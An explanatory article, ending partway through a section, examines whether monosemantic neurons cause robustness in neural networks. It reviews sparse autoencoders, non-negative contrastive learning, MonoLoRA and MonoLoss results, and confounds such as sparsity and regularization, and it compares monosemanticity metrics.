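# Does monosemanticity itself make neural networks more robust? Confounds in the evidence

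## What do monosemanticity and robustness mean, and when does one cause the other?

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a single number, its activation. The list of a layer's activations for a given input is the layer's representation of that input. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept, such as a dog's snout, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. A network is robust if it keeps its accuracy under some stated disturbance, such as wrong labels in its training data or noise in the pictures it classifies.

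Monosemanticity mostly interests interpretability researchers, who study how networks work inside, because a neuron with one meaning is much easier to understand. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a review of the field, describes polysemanticity, where one neuron has several meanings, as a major challenge. Many researchers have assumed that monosemanticity somewhat reduces accuracy. *Beyond Interpretability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argued that it makes networks more robust as well as easier to interpret, and reported gains of up to 13.7 percentage points under heavy label noise. Measuring such a gain is much easier than showing that monosemanticity caused it.

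### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve in a picture or the color red. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They used the last one, though they admitted it is slightly circular. Zhang and colleagues often use "feature" to mean the representation itself or one of its coordinates, so a "monosemantic feature" in their paper is a coordinate that responds to one concept.

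Elhage and colleagues think of features as directions in the space of activations. A layer with two neurons can represent more than two features, even though only two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other. They showed this by training a very small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

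In the pentagon, neighboring directions are 72° apart. If only one feature is present, the reading along a neighbor's direction is cos 72°, or about 0.31, when it should be zero. Readings along the two farther directions are about −0.81, which a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) removes. A threshold can filter out the 0.31 as well. But if both neighbors of an absent feature are present at once, the false readings add up to 0.62, which looks a lot like the feature itself. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. It does little harm when features rarely occur together.

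This arrangement, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, is called superposition. It makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable. If one corner of the pentagon points straight up, the vertical neuron responds to all five features and the horizontal neuron responds to four.

The reverse doesn't hold. Two features can be at right angles to each other but at 45° to the neurons' axes. They then don't interfere, yet both neurons respond to both features. A rotation (multiplying the representation by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves all distances and information) would align each feature with its own neuron. So a network can be polysemantic because its features overlap or because they aren't aligned with the neurons, and evidence about one case may not apply to the other. Zhang and colleagues' theoretical argument concerns overlap, because it compares a coordinate that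 carries one feature with a coordinate that carries the difference of two features.

### The methods and the probe

The most common tool for getting monosemantic units out of a trained network is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained to reconstruct the first network's activations from a few active units. In the version Zhang and colleagues used, an encoder turns the activations into a new, usually longer, list of numbers, keeps the K largest, and sets the rest to zero. A linear decoder then approximates the original activations from this list, and training minimizes the squared error. Researchers hope that with so few units allowed to be active, each will learn to represent one thing.

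Non-negative contrastive learning (NCL) instead changes how the first network trains. Ordinary contrastive learning trains a network, without labels, to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same picture and dissimilar ones to different pictures. NCL adds the requirement that no value in the representation be negative, which a ReLU at the output can enforce. The method measures similarity by multiplying two representations coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. Without negative values, the products can't cancel, so two pictures can have zero similarity only if they share no active coordinate. This pushes many values to zero and pushes different kinds of pictures to use different coordinates.

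Researchers often compare representations using a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on top of a frozen network. The probe's accuracy indicates how easily a simple classifier can predict the answer from the representation.

"Sparse" has two meanings in this literature. A feature is sparse if it is rarely present in the data. A representation is sparse if most of its values are zero on a typical input. SAEs and NCL increase this second kind, called activation sparsity.

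### Kinds of robustness

Label noise means wrong answers in the training data. Zhang and colleagues flipped each training label, with a fixed probability, to one of the other classes at random. Even at a rate of 90%, a classifier can do well if it learns the overall pattern. With 100 classes, 10% of the pictures of boathouses still carry the label "boathouse", while each of the 99 wrong labels gets less than 1%, so the right label is about eleven times as common as any wrong one. A classifier that fits individual labels will do badly, so label noise is largely a test of overfitting, i.e. fitting the accidents of the training set. Training on few examples tests for much the same weakness, so it would not be surprising if one remedy helped with both.

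The other kinds of robustness concern the inputs a network receives after training. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as the probability that the classifier is right, averaged over a set of corruptions such as blur, snow and JPEG compression. Its benchmark, ImageNet-C, has 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Adversarial robustness is the classifier's accuracy in the worst case, when someone picks the change to the input that is most damaging for that particular classifier, within a small size limit.

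Distribution shift is a change in the mix of inputs between training and use, though Zhang and colleagues also count noise added to test pictures. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) gives the example of Waterbirds, a dataset in which land birds usually appear against land and water birds against water. A classifier can score well in training by using the background, then fail on birds whose background doesn't match their type.

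There's no general reason for a gain in one of these to carry over to another. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from maliciously altered inputs, can increase reliance on misleading cues like the background. Wang and colleagues found that it can also reduce it. They analyzed linear classifiers on idealized data with one reliable and one misleading cue, and allowed each coordinate of the input to change by a small fixed amount. Adversarial training reduced reliance on the misleading cue when that cue was only moderately correlated with the label. When the correlation was very strong, it did so only if the reliable cue was easier to learn.

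The evidence on corruptions is similarly mixed. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2019) concluded from experiments that the two are independent, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one adversarial defense helped substantially against everyday perturbations. Robustness does not always transfer even between adversarial attacks. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) cites a proof by Tramèr and Boneh that, on a simple task, robustness to small changes in every pixel does not transfer to rotations and shifts of the picture, or vice versa. So a claim that monosemanticity makes networks "robust" needs evidence for each kind of robustness.

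How robustness is scored also matters, since a network may do better on corrupted pictures simply because it does better on all pictures. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, makes far fewer errors on ImageNet-C than the older AlexNet. But Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress from one generation of networks to the next in how much accuracy they lose between clean and corrupted pictures.

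### Why nobody can just turn monosemanticity up

No training setup controls monosemanticity directly, so researchers can't vary it alone to test whether it causes robustness. They instead change a loss, an activation function or a module, which alters several properties of the network at once.

On the interventionist view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, X causes Y if a "surgical" change to X would change Y. A change is surgical if any effect it has on Y goes through X. Giving patients a pill fails this test if the act of giving it makes them feel better whatever the pill contains. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) similarly write that an action that counts as an intervention on a treatment should presumably change the treatment and not other aspects of the system.

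An intervention that fails in this way is "fat-handed". Krickel's *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance* quotes the philosopher James Woodward, who applies the term to interventions that change X but also change other variables that affect Y and are not on the route through X. Adding a ReLU to the output of a network looks like a clear case. It may make neurons more monosemantic, but it also sets many activations to zero, rules out representations with negative values, and blocks the training signal through the neurons it has switched off.

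The causal graph therefore has at least two routes from the method to the result:

- method → monosemanticity → robustness
- method → sparsity, capacity or training dynamics → robustness

Capacity is the range of functions a model can represent, or the amount of information a representation can carry. Training dynamics are how the weights change during training. If a researcher observes only that the method raised both monosemanticity and robustness, either route, or a mixture of the two, could explain the result.

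The second route is realistic, at least for corruptions. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) changed only the learning schedule of a ResNet-50's early layers. One variant froze those layers early in training, and another reset them to an earlier state partway through and let them change only slowly afterwards. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 42.5% with freezing and 43.1% with resetting. Neither variant was designed to give neurons a single meaning. Yang and colleagues didn't measure monosemanticity, so it may have changed too, but a method that happens to disturb early training could plausibly gain a few points of robustness this way.

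In *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*, Scheines distinguishes two kinds of fat-hand intervention. If the intervention affects the outcome through a third variable that researchers can measure, they can compare cases in which that variable is the same. If it affects the outcome directly, causal inference fails. In practice, inference also fails when nobody has thought to measure the side effect.

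Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, distinguish "hard" interventions, which take over a variable completely, from "soft" ones, which only shift it and leave its other causes in place. The methods in this literature are soft interventions, because the data, the architecture and the random starting weights still influence how monosemantic the neurons become. These factors also influence robustness.

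### Confounders and mediators

A confounder is usually a common cause of the supposed cause and the effect, as when age influences both which treatment patients get and how well they recover. Here the common cause is the method used to increase monosemanticity, and the confounders that matter are any side effects of the method that could improve robustness without monosemanticity playing a part. A mediator is a step on the causal path between a cause and its effect. In Scheines's example, exposure leads to infection, which leads to symptoms. Exposure is still a cause of the symptoms, even though it produces them only through infection.

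Regularization, meaning anything in training that limits how closely a model fits its training data, could be a mediator between monosemanticity and robustness or a rival explanation for the robustness. Suppose a method makes neurons more monosemantic, reduces overfitting, and raises accuracy under label noise. If overfitting fell because each neuron had one meaning, regularization is a mediator and the causal claim is true. If the method would have reduced overfitting whatever the neurons meant, regularization is a rival explanation and the causal claim is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues' paper contains both ideas. They conclude that keeping representations monosemantic during finetuning acts as "an effective regularizer", which makes regularization a mediator. But when they introduce their method for language models, they write that it encourages sparse updates, which help prevent overfitting,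 and that explanation requires only sparsity, not monosemanticity.

Statistics alone can't show whether overfitting is a confounder or a mediator. In either case, the link between monosemanticity and robustness should disappear when researchers compare only networks that overfit equally, just as knowing who was exposed to a disease doesn't help a doctor predict symptoms once she knows who is infected. If a standard regularizer gave an ordinary polysemantic network the same gain in robustness, that would show that monosemanticity isn't needed for the gain, which matters in practice. But monosemanticity could still be another way to reduce overfitting. More informative experiments would change what the neurons respond to while keeping the side effects fixed, or produce the side effects without the monosemanticity.

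Sparsity is hard to separate cleanly from monosemanticity because it may be part of what monosemanticity consists of. If a dataset has 100 equally common classes and a neuron responds to exactly one of them, it must be inactive on 99% of the inputs. Krickel describes the general problem that one cannot change a whole without changing some of its parts, so any intervention on the whole will look fat-handed. According to Krickel, Woodward's remedy is to exempt variables that have a non-causal relation to the one being changed, such as definition or constitution. On that view, the sparsity that comes with having one meaning shouldn't count against monosemanticity.

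Giving a neuron a single rare meaning makes it sparse, but a neuron can be sparse without having any meaning. For example, a neuron that fires on a random 1% of pictures is exactly as sparse as one that fires only for a class making up 1% of the pictures. Researchers can therefore hold sparsity fixed and vary meaning.

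## What robustness gains have been reported for monosemantic features?

Most of the evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who compared ordinary and monosemantic features in tests with wrong labels, altered images or small training sets, and when fine-tuning a language model. The monosemantic features usually did better, by between almost zero and 13.6 percentage points. Two other teams reported smaller gains in 2026, and one ran a control that Zhang and colleagues did not.

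### The four methods

The image experiments train ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, with SimCLR, a standard form of contrastive learning. During training, a second small network called the projector turns ResNet-18's output into a list of 2,048 numbers, and SimCLR computes its loss from these lists. Training runs for 200 epochs (passes through the training images).

If f(x) is the list for picture x and f₊(x) = ReLU(f(x)), NCL minimizes

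L = −E log [ exp(f₊(x)·f₊(x⁺)) / ( exp(f₊(x)·f₊(x⁺)) + (1/M) Σᵢ exp(f₊(x)·f₊(xᵢ⁻)) ) ]

Here x and x⁺ are altered copies of the same picture, the xᵢ⁻ are M other pictures, and E is the average over the data. Ordinary contrastive learning uses f in place of f₊.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (NCL). They pointed out that rotating all the representations of an ordinary contrastive network doesn't change their inner products or the loss, so ordinary training doesn't tie a feature to a particular neuron. NCL mostly removes this freedom to rotate, because it doesn't allow negative values and rotating a sparse non-negative representation usually produces some.

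The second method, the SAE, leaves the pretrained network alone. It computes

z = TopK(V(f(x) − b) + c) and f̂(x) = Dz + b

where f̂(x) is the reconstruction, V and D are learned matrices, and b and c are learned offsets. TopK keeps the 256 largest values, and the linear probe reads z instead of f(x). Most SAEs have many more units than inputs, which gives overlapping features room to separate. This one has 2,048 of each.

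For fine-tuning, where the whole network keeps learning, Zhang and colleagues changed the standard cross-entropy loss in the same way as NCL changes the contrastive loss. With w_c for the classifier's weights for class c and y for the given label, the non-negative version is

L = −E log [ exp(f₊(x)·w_y) / Σ_c exp(f₊(x)·w_c) ]

The last method, MonoLoRA, is for language models. It modifies LoRA, a cheap way to fine-tune a large model, which freezes each weight matrix W₀ and learns two thin matrices A and B, so that a layer outputs y = W₀x + ABx. In the preprint of their paper, Zhang and colleagues give the modified layer as

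y = W₀x + σ(Aσ(Bσ(x)))

where σ is a ReLU. The outermost ReLU means that fine-tuning can raise a layer's outputs but never lower them, and the innermost one discards all negative inputs to the update. These are severe restrictions, whatever the neurons end up meaning.

### Wrong labels

Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, then trained a linear probe for 50 epochs with a fraction of the labels wrong. The table gives accuracy (%) on correctly labeled validation photographs.

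| Wrong labels | Ordinary | SAE | NCL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 66.8 | 66.1 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 63.3 | 65.2 | 65.5 |
| 30% | 60.1 | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| 60% | 54.9 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| 90% | 34.5 | 45.7 | 48.1 |

Ordinary, SAE and NCL features perform nearly equally well with clean labels. At 90% label noise, SAE features are 11.2 points ahead of ordinary features, and NCL features are 13.6 points ahead. (The figure in the paper's text is 13.7, as in the preprint.) The reported spread is only a few tenths of a point, so luck is not a plausible explanation for these gaps.

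The SAE result is impressive because both probes use the same frozen network. Since z is computed from f(x), it can't contain information about the picture that f(x) lacks. The 11-point gain must come from how the probe learns from the same information, or less of it, in a different form.

On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 classes, the gains at 90% label noise were 9.6 points for NCL and 2.6 for the SAE. However, NCL's accuracy was 52.8% with clean labels and 54.2% with 10% of them wrong. Wrong labels shouldn't help, so the clean probe was probably not trained as well as it could have been, and its settings may have affected other results too.

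On both datasets, NCL gained most, followed by the SAE and then the ordinary features. The three rank in the same order on Zhang and colleagues' measure of monosemanticity, as would be expected if monosemanticity were the cause, but they also rank in that order on sparsity. Wang and colleagues found that about 90% of NCL's values are zero for a typical picture, while ordinary contrastive features have almost no zeros. The SAE is built so that 87.5% of its values are zero.

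### Altered pictures

Zhang and colleagues next trained the probes on clean pictures with correct labels and altered only the validation pictures. The gains were much smaller. Under the strongest Gaussian noise (random changes to every pixel, with a standard deviation of 0.6), accuracy was 28.9% for ordinary features, 30.7% for the SAE and 33.3% for NCL. Under the strongest uniform noise, NCL beat ordinary features by 1.2 points and the SAE beat them by 0.4.

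They also used three existing collections of unusual pictures:

| Pictures | Ordinary | SAE | NCL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sketches | 23.5 | 24.4 | 25.2 |
| Stylized (photographs with altered textures) | 16.5 | 17.2 | 18.7 |
| Corrupted | 31.7 | 32.5 | 33.6 |

NCL gains about two points on each, and the SAE gains less than one. These gains are real in the sense that the methods started from almost the same clean accuracy, but they are small enough that details of the set-up could affect them.

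Wang and colleagues had already run a similar comparison, and the two papers share three authors. NCL gained 0.9 points on sketches and 1.6 each on stylized and corrupted pictures. They probed ResNet-18's own output, below the projector, where NCL's ReLU does not act directly. NCL may have made that layer more monosemantic as well, but they didn't report a consistency score for it. NCL may also simply train a slightly better network, since it was 0.7 points ahead on clean pictures at that layer.

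### Fine-tuning on few or wrong labels

In the fine-tuning experiments, the network started from the same kind of contrastive pretraining and then trained for 100 epochs on labeled ImageNet-100 images, with either the ordinary or the non-negative loss. With 10% of the training images, validation accuracy was 49.2% for the ordinary loss and 52.9% for the non-negative loss. The gap shrank to 2.0 points with 20% of the images, 1.7 with half and 0.5 with all of them. With 10% of the images, the non-negative loss had lower training accuracy (83.6% versus 88.5%) despite its higher validation accuracy, which usually indicates less overfitting.

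The gains were again large with all the images but many wrong labels. Accuracy rose from 32.7% to 46.2% when 80% of the labels were wrong, and from 15.3% to 28.3% when 90% were wrong.

The exact intervention isn't entirely clear. A standard ResNet-18 ends with a ReLU followed by averaging, so its outputs are never negative, and another ReLU would leave them unchanged. If the classifier took ResNet-18's outputs directly, as the description of the experiment implies, the two losses would be identical. Since the results differ, either the ReLU acted on some later layer, such as the projector, or the code also constrained the classifier's weights, as Wang and colleagues' original version of the loss does.

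Wang and colleagues also ran a control that is missing from the later paper. With clean labels and all of ImageNet-100, the non-negative loss raised fine-tuned accuracy from 78.6% to 80.2%. Adding a small network with no constraint on signs before the classifier instead raised it to 81.1%, and using both raised it to 82.0%. The small network was not aimed at monosemanticity, yet it improved clean accuracy more than the non-negative loss did, though the loss still added 0.9 points on top. Nobody has reported the same comparison under label noise, where the gains are largest.

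### Fine-tuning a language model

Fine-tuning a chat model can weaken its training to refuse harmful requests, even when the new data are harmless. Zhang and colleagues tested whether MonoLoRA prevents this in Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. In separate runs of 5,000 examples each, they fine-tuned the model on SST-2, where the task is to decide whether a film review is positive, and on Dolly, a collection of instructions and answers. Two other models, ShieldGemma-9B and Beavertails-7B, then scored its responses to risky prompts, with lower scores meaning safer responses.

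| Fine-tuned on | Method | ShieldGemma | Beavertails | Task score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (none) | – | 4.83 | 20.90 | – |
| SST-2 | LoRA | 7.90 | 20.60 | 92.78 |
| SST-2 | MonoLoRA | 3.53 | 20.00 | 94.84 |
| Dolly | LoRA | 6.12 | 23.80 | 14.08 |
| Dolly | MonoLoRA | 6.04 | 22.60 | 14.48 |

According to ShieldGemma's scores, MonoLoRA had a large advantage over ordinary LoRA after fine-tuning on SST-2 and almost none after Dolly. By the Beavertails model's scores, ordinary LoRA did no damage on SST-2, so there was nothing for MonoLoRA to prevent, and the larger advantage came on Dolly. The striking SST-2 result therefore depends on using ShieldGemma as the judge.

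The SST-2 run also went through its examples 20 times, while the Dolly run did so only once and had much less opportunity to overfit. That could explain why ShieldGemma's scores barely differ after Dolly. If so, MonoLoRA mostly helps when someone trains for too long, which they could fix by stopping earlier.

There is no direct evidence that MonoLoRA made anything monosemantic. Zhang and colleagues used the share of zeros among the intermediate activations as a proxy for monosemanticity. That share was between 37% and 46% for MonoLoRA and zero for LoRA, but adding ReLUs would produce many zeros whether or not the features were monosemantic.

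### Correct answers and class-consistent neurons

In one analysis, Zhang and colleagues avoided comparing different methods by using a single ordinary contrastive network and a probe trained with 90% wrong labels. They found the most active coordinate for each validation picture. To measure how consistently that coordinate responds to one class, they calculated what share of the pictures that activate it belong to its most common class. On both ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-100, this share was on average more than five percentage points higher for pictures the probe classified correctly than for those it misclassified.

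They also found that for boathouses, the class with the highest accuracy, the coordinate with the largest classifier weight responded most strongly to boathouses. For jeans, the class with the lowest accuracy, the corresponding coordinate responded to pictures from several classes.

The network is the same throughout, so the side effects of NCL or an SAE can't explain this correlation. But some classes are easier than others, and that would produce the same pattern even if monosemanticity did nothing. Boathouses look alike and not much else looks like them, so a network can easily learn a coordinate for them alone and a classifier can easily recognize them. Jeans are harder because they appear on all kinds of people in all kinds of places. The same confound applies to individual pictures, since a typical boathouse is both easier to classify and more likely to activate the boathouse coordinate.

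The measure makes the problem worse because a coordinate scores highly if its activity correlates with one class, which is nearly the same as being useful for predicting that class. We should therefore expect classifiers to do better with such coordinates. A better test would compare equally difficult images, or change how consistent a coordinate is and check whether accuracy changes with it.

### What changed along with monosemanticity

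| Comparison | Held fixed | Changed besides monosemanticity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NCL and ordinary probe | Architecture, pretraining pictures, number of epochs | All the pretrained weights; about 90% zeros; no negative values; some coordinates never active |
| SAE and ordinary probe | The frozen network, the labels, number of epochs | 87.5% zeros; information lost in reconstruction; the size of the values; an extra trained layer |
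| Non-negative and ordinary fine-tuning | Type of pretraining, training pictures, number of epochs | No negative values; no training signal through neurons set to zero; possibly constrained classifier weights |
| MonoLoRA and LoRA | Llama-2, the examples, the sizes of A and B | Three ReLUs in each update; updates that can only raise outputs; roughly 40% zeros |

The probe results also depend on which layer the probes read. Zhang and colleagues write that the classifier follows the frozen backbone, which would normally mean it reads ResNet-18's 512 outputs, but their results fit the projector's 2,048 outputs better. Their SAE takes 2,048 inputs, and their baseline of 66.8% is exactly what Wang and colleagues had earlier reported for ordinary features when they probed the projector's output. Wang and colleagues got 68.7% when they probed the layer below.

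If this is right, the 34.5% baseline comes from a layer that people usually discard after pretraining because the layer below gives better accuracy. Zhang and colleagues don't report testing whether an ordinary probe on that lower layer would be more robust to wrong labels.

The results also differ at the projector's output. With clean labels, Wang and colleagues found NCL 2.1 points ahead of ordinary features, while Zhang and colleagues found the two equal. Apparently similar set-ups can therefore differ by about two points, as much as the gains on sketches and corrupted pictures but far less than the gains at 90% label noise.

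Another gap is that the appendix gives the number of epochs but not the probe's optimizer (the rule by which training updates the weights), learning rate or weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The README for Zhang and colleagues' code lists a separate configuration file for each method and type of noise, so neither document establishes that the probes trained under the same settings. Even identical settings would not make the comparison entirely fair, because a learning rate has a larger effect when the inputs are larger, and an SAE changes the size of the inputs.

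The most useful missing control is a representation that is just as sparse but no more meaningful, such as an SAE with random weights and the same TopK step. This would show how much of the 11-point gain remains. The paper also doesn't test an ordinary probe with carefully tuned weight decay or early stopping, or an SAE with more or fewer active units. For MonoLoRA, the obvious comparison is a LoRA that trains for fewer epochs or has smaller matrices. Zhang and colleagues support their explanation with a toy model and two theorems, but these can't show which of the side effects mattered in the real networks.

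### MonoLoss

Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, put a measure of monosemanticity directly into the training loss. For each neuron k they compute

MSₖ = Σ aₖₙ aₖₘ sₙₘ / Σ aₖₙ aₖₘ

where the sums run over all pairs of pictures n and m, aₖₙ is the neuron's activation on picture n, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and sₙₘ is the similarity of the two pictures. The score is high if the pictures that activate the neuron resemble each other. During fine-tuning they add λ(1 − the average score) to the usual loss, so λ sets how strongly training rewards monosemanticity.

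The main result is a 0.6-point accuracy gain for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, the full 1,000-class version of ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 80.34% without the extra term to 80.93% with it at λ = 0.1. But at λ = 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07, accuracy was 80.29%, 80.25% and 80.31%, slightly below the baseline. It would be strange for monosemanticity to have no effect at 0.07 but help at 0.1, and there are no repeated runs to rule out chance. For CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, the best gain on ImageNet-1K was 0.07 points.

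The CIFAR-100 results are more convincing. Both models beat their baselines at every value of λ, though by at most 0.43 points.

These figures all measure accuracy on clean images after training with correct labels, so they aren't evidence of robustness in any sense used here. But they count against the view that monosemanticity must reduce accuracy.

Other differences could also explain the gains. The similarities sₙₘ come from a frozen copy of CLIP, so the extra term passes on some of CLIP's information about which pictures belong together. ResNet-50 might benefit from that information even if its neurons stayed polysemantic. Activations were also sparser in one comparison on CIFAR-10, where a neuron in the ordinary network was active on 2,837 pictures and the neuron of the same rank in the MonoLoss network on 73. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also added a new linear layer for the term, because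 applying it to the last layer led to overfitting. They don't state whether the baseline had this layer as well.

### SAE-FT

CLIP can classify pictures without further training by matching them to descriptions of the classes. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet makes it much better at ImageNet but often worse on unusual pictures. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this decline by keeping the model close to the features it already had.

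Their method, SAE-FT, first trains an SAE with 2,048 units, 16 of them active at a time, on the original model's representations. During fine-tuning, it adds two penalties to the usual loss. The first is ‖Δr − DΔs‖², where Δr is the change in a picture's representation, Δs is the change in its SAE activations, and D is the SAE's decoder. This penalty discourages changes that the SAE's features can't express. The second discourages activating any SAE unit that was inactive for that picture in the original model. The model can still strengthen or weaken features that were already active. After training, the classifier uses CLIP's ordinary polysemantic representation, without the SAE.

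With the smaller of two CLIP models, SAE-FT reached 82.9% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 64.6% on four shifted versions of it, including sketches and artistic renditions. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 81.3% on ImageNet and averaged 59.1% on the shifted versions. The best earlier methods averaged 64.4% under shift.

Morelli and colleagues also tried a simpler penalty, λ‖Δr‖², which discourages any change to the representation without regard to features. It gave 82.8% on ImageNet and 64.5% under shift. This penalty, which uses no SAE, therefore recovers 5.4 of the 5.5 points gained under shift. Morelli and colleagues call the remaining gain "marginal". The label-noise experiments lack this kind of control.

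SAE-FT kept more of the original features. The overlap between the SAE units active before and after fine-tuning was 0.78, compared with 0.67 for the simple penalty and 0.19 for ordinary fine-tuning. If preserving individual monosemantic features were what made the model robust, the rise from 0.67 to 0.78 should have improved robustness by more than a tenth of a point.

The best evidence for SAE-FT comes from iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, where the shifted test uses new camera locations. CLIP does badly there without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning has to change it more. SAE-FT scored 38.1 on the shifted test, compared with 34.7 for the simple penalty and 35.6 for ordinary fine-tuning. The standard deviation over three runs of SAE-FT was 1.6, so the advantage is probably real. On FMoW, a set of satellite images, SAE-FT and the simple penalty tied at 42.8.

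SAE-FT was also sensitive to the SAE's size and to how many units were active at a time. Halving or doubling either lowered the average under shift to between 60.7% and 62.4%, below that of the simple penalty. Morelli and colleagues did not retune the strength of the penalties for these variants, so the drop may be due more to how strongly each one limited changes to the model than to the quality of its features.

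## Do the measures of monosemanticity measure the same thing?

Researchers score monosemanticity in at least nine ways, and the scores often disagree. Some require class labels, some require a second network to measure how similar images are, and others use only activations or weights. Several also improve just because a neuron fires less often. The methods behind most of the reported robustness gains make activations sparser, so if a score mostly reflects sparsity, it can't show that the neurons' meaning contributed to those gains.

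### Scores that need labels

Zhang and colleagues' image results rely on semantic consistency, a score they took from Wang and colleagues. For neuron j,

SCⱼ = (pictures of the most common class among those that activate j) / (all pictures that activate j)

The reported figure is an average over neurons. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues call the same quantity binary class purity. They also use a weighted version, which adds up activations instead of counting pictures, so strong responses count for more.

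The class selectivity index compares average activations:

CSI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation on all other images. The index runs from 0 to 1 if activations are never negative.

*Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) proposed the Feature Monosemanticity Score. According to *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026), the score uses the change in a concept classifier's performance when researchers remove or add features. If one feature carries the whole concept, removing it should lower performance a lot, and adding others should improve it little.

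All these scores need labels for the right concepts. Image datasets usually label objects, so a neuron that responds to stripes, wherever they appear, will look polysemantic.

### Scores that compare pictures

MonoScore doesn't need labels. Pach, Karthik and colleagues introduced it in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, and MonoLoss later turned it into a training target. The score depends on the encoder, the frozen network used to measure the similarity between the images that activate a neuron.

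Filus and Pokuciński wanted a score that needs neither labels nor an encoder. Their Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS) describes each picture n by the set Bₙ of SAE units it activates. For unit k,

TMSₖ = average of |Bₙ ∩ Bₘ| / |Bₙ ∪ Bₘ| over pairs of pictures n and m that both activate k

A unit counts as active when its value exceeds its own average on the training data. If two pictures activate 10 units each and share five of them, their similarity is 5/15, or 0.33.

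TMS measures how alike whole pictures are. A unit that responds to stripes may therefore score badly, because zebras and striped shirts have little else in common, while a unit that responds to both cows and grass may score well, because cows usually stand on grass.

### Scores that use only activations or weights

The Monosemantic Scale is the squared deviation of an activation z from its mean, divided by the variance:

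φ(z) = (z − mean)² / variance

A neuron with one meaning should usually be inactive and occasionally fire strongly. Activation sparsity, the share of activation values that are zero, is based on a similar assumption.

Another score, ‖w‖·b, requires no data and multiplies the length of a neuron's input weight vector by its bias. Researchers read a strongly negative product as a sign of superposition, because a negative bias filters out the small false readings that overlapping features cause. But the product depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weights quadruples the product without changing the network's behavior.

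Decorrelation is the last of these proxies. It is high when the covariances between different neurons are close to zero.

### Three invented neurons

Imagine 1,000 pictures, 100 from each of 10 classes, and three neurons that are either on (1) or off (0):

- The boat neuron fires on all 100 pictures of boats.
- The stripe neuron fires on 50 pictures each of zebras, tigers, shirts and flags, all of them striped.
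- The random neuron fires on 10 arbitrary pictures. By chance, three are from one class and the other seven are from seven different classes.

For MonoScore, assume that the encoder gives a similarity of 0.8 to two pictures of the same class, 0.5 to two striped pictures of different classes, and 0.2 to any other pair.

| Neuron | Pictures that activate it | Monosemantic Scale when on | Semantic consistency | Class selectivity | MonoScore |
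| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boat | 100 | 9 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Stripe | 200 | 4 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Random | 10 | 99 | 30% | 0.59 | 0.24 |

The Monosemantic Scale ranks the random neuron first. For an on/off neuron that fires on a share p of the pictures, the scale equals (1 − p)/p when the neuron is on, so it depends only on how rarely the neuron fires. Semantic consistency and class selectivity correctly rank the boat neuron first, but they rank the random neuron above the stripe neuron. Only MonoScore ranks both the boat and stripe neurons above the random one.

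MonoScore gets this right partly because the imagined encoder rates two striped pictures as more similar than other pairs from different classes. If it didn't, the stripe neuron would score 0.35. So would a neuron that fires on half the pictures in each of four unrelated classes, which is a clear case of polysemanticity.

### Semantic consistency depends heavily on sparsity

Measuring semantic consistency requires a rule for when a neuron counts as "activated". Wang and colleagues treat values smaller than 0.00001 as zero when they measure sparsity, but they don't give a cutoff for semantic consistency. *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (Cui, Zhang and Hu, 2026) follows the same definition of semantic consistency and counts a coordinate as active if its absolute value is above 0.00001.

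Ordinary contrastive features are almost never that close to zero, so every coordinate counts as active on practically every picture. With 100 equally common classes, the most common class among the activating pictures then makes up 1% of them, whatever the coordinate represents. A coordinate with a value of 10 for boathouses and 0.01 for everything else would still score 1%.

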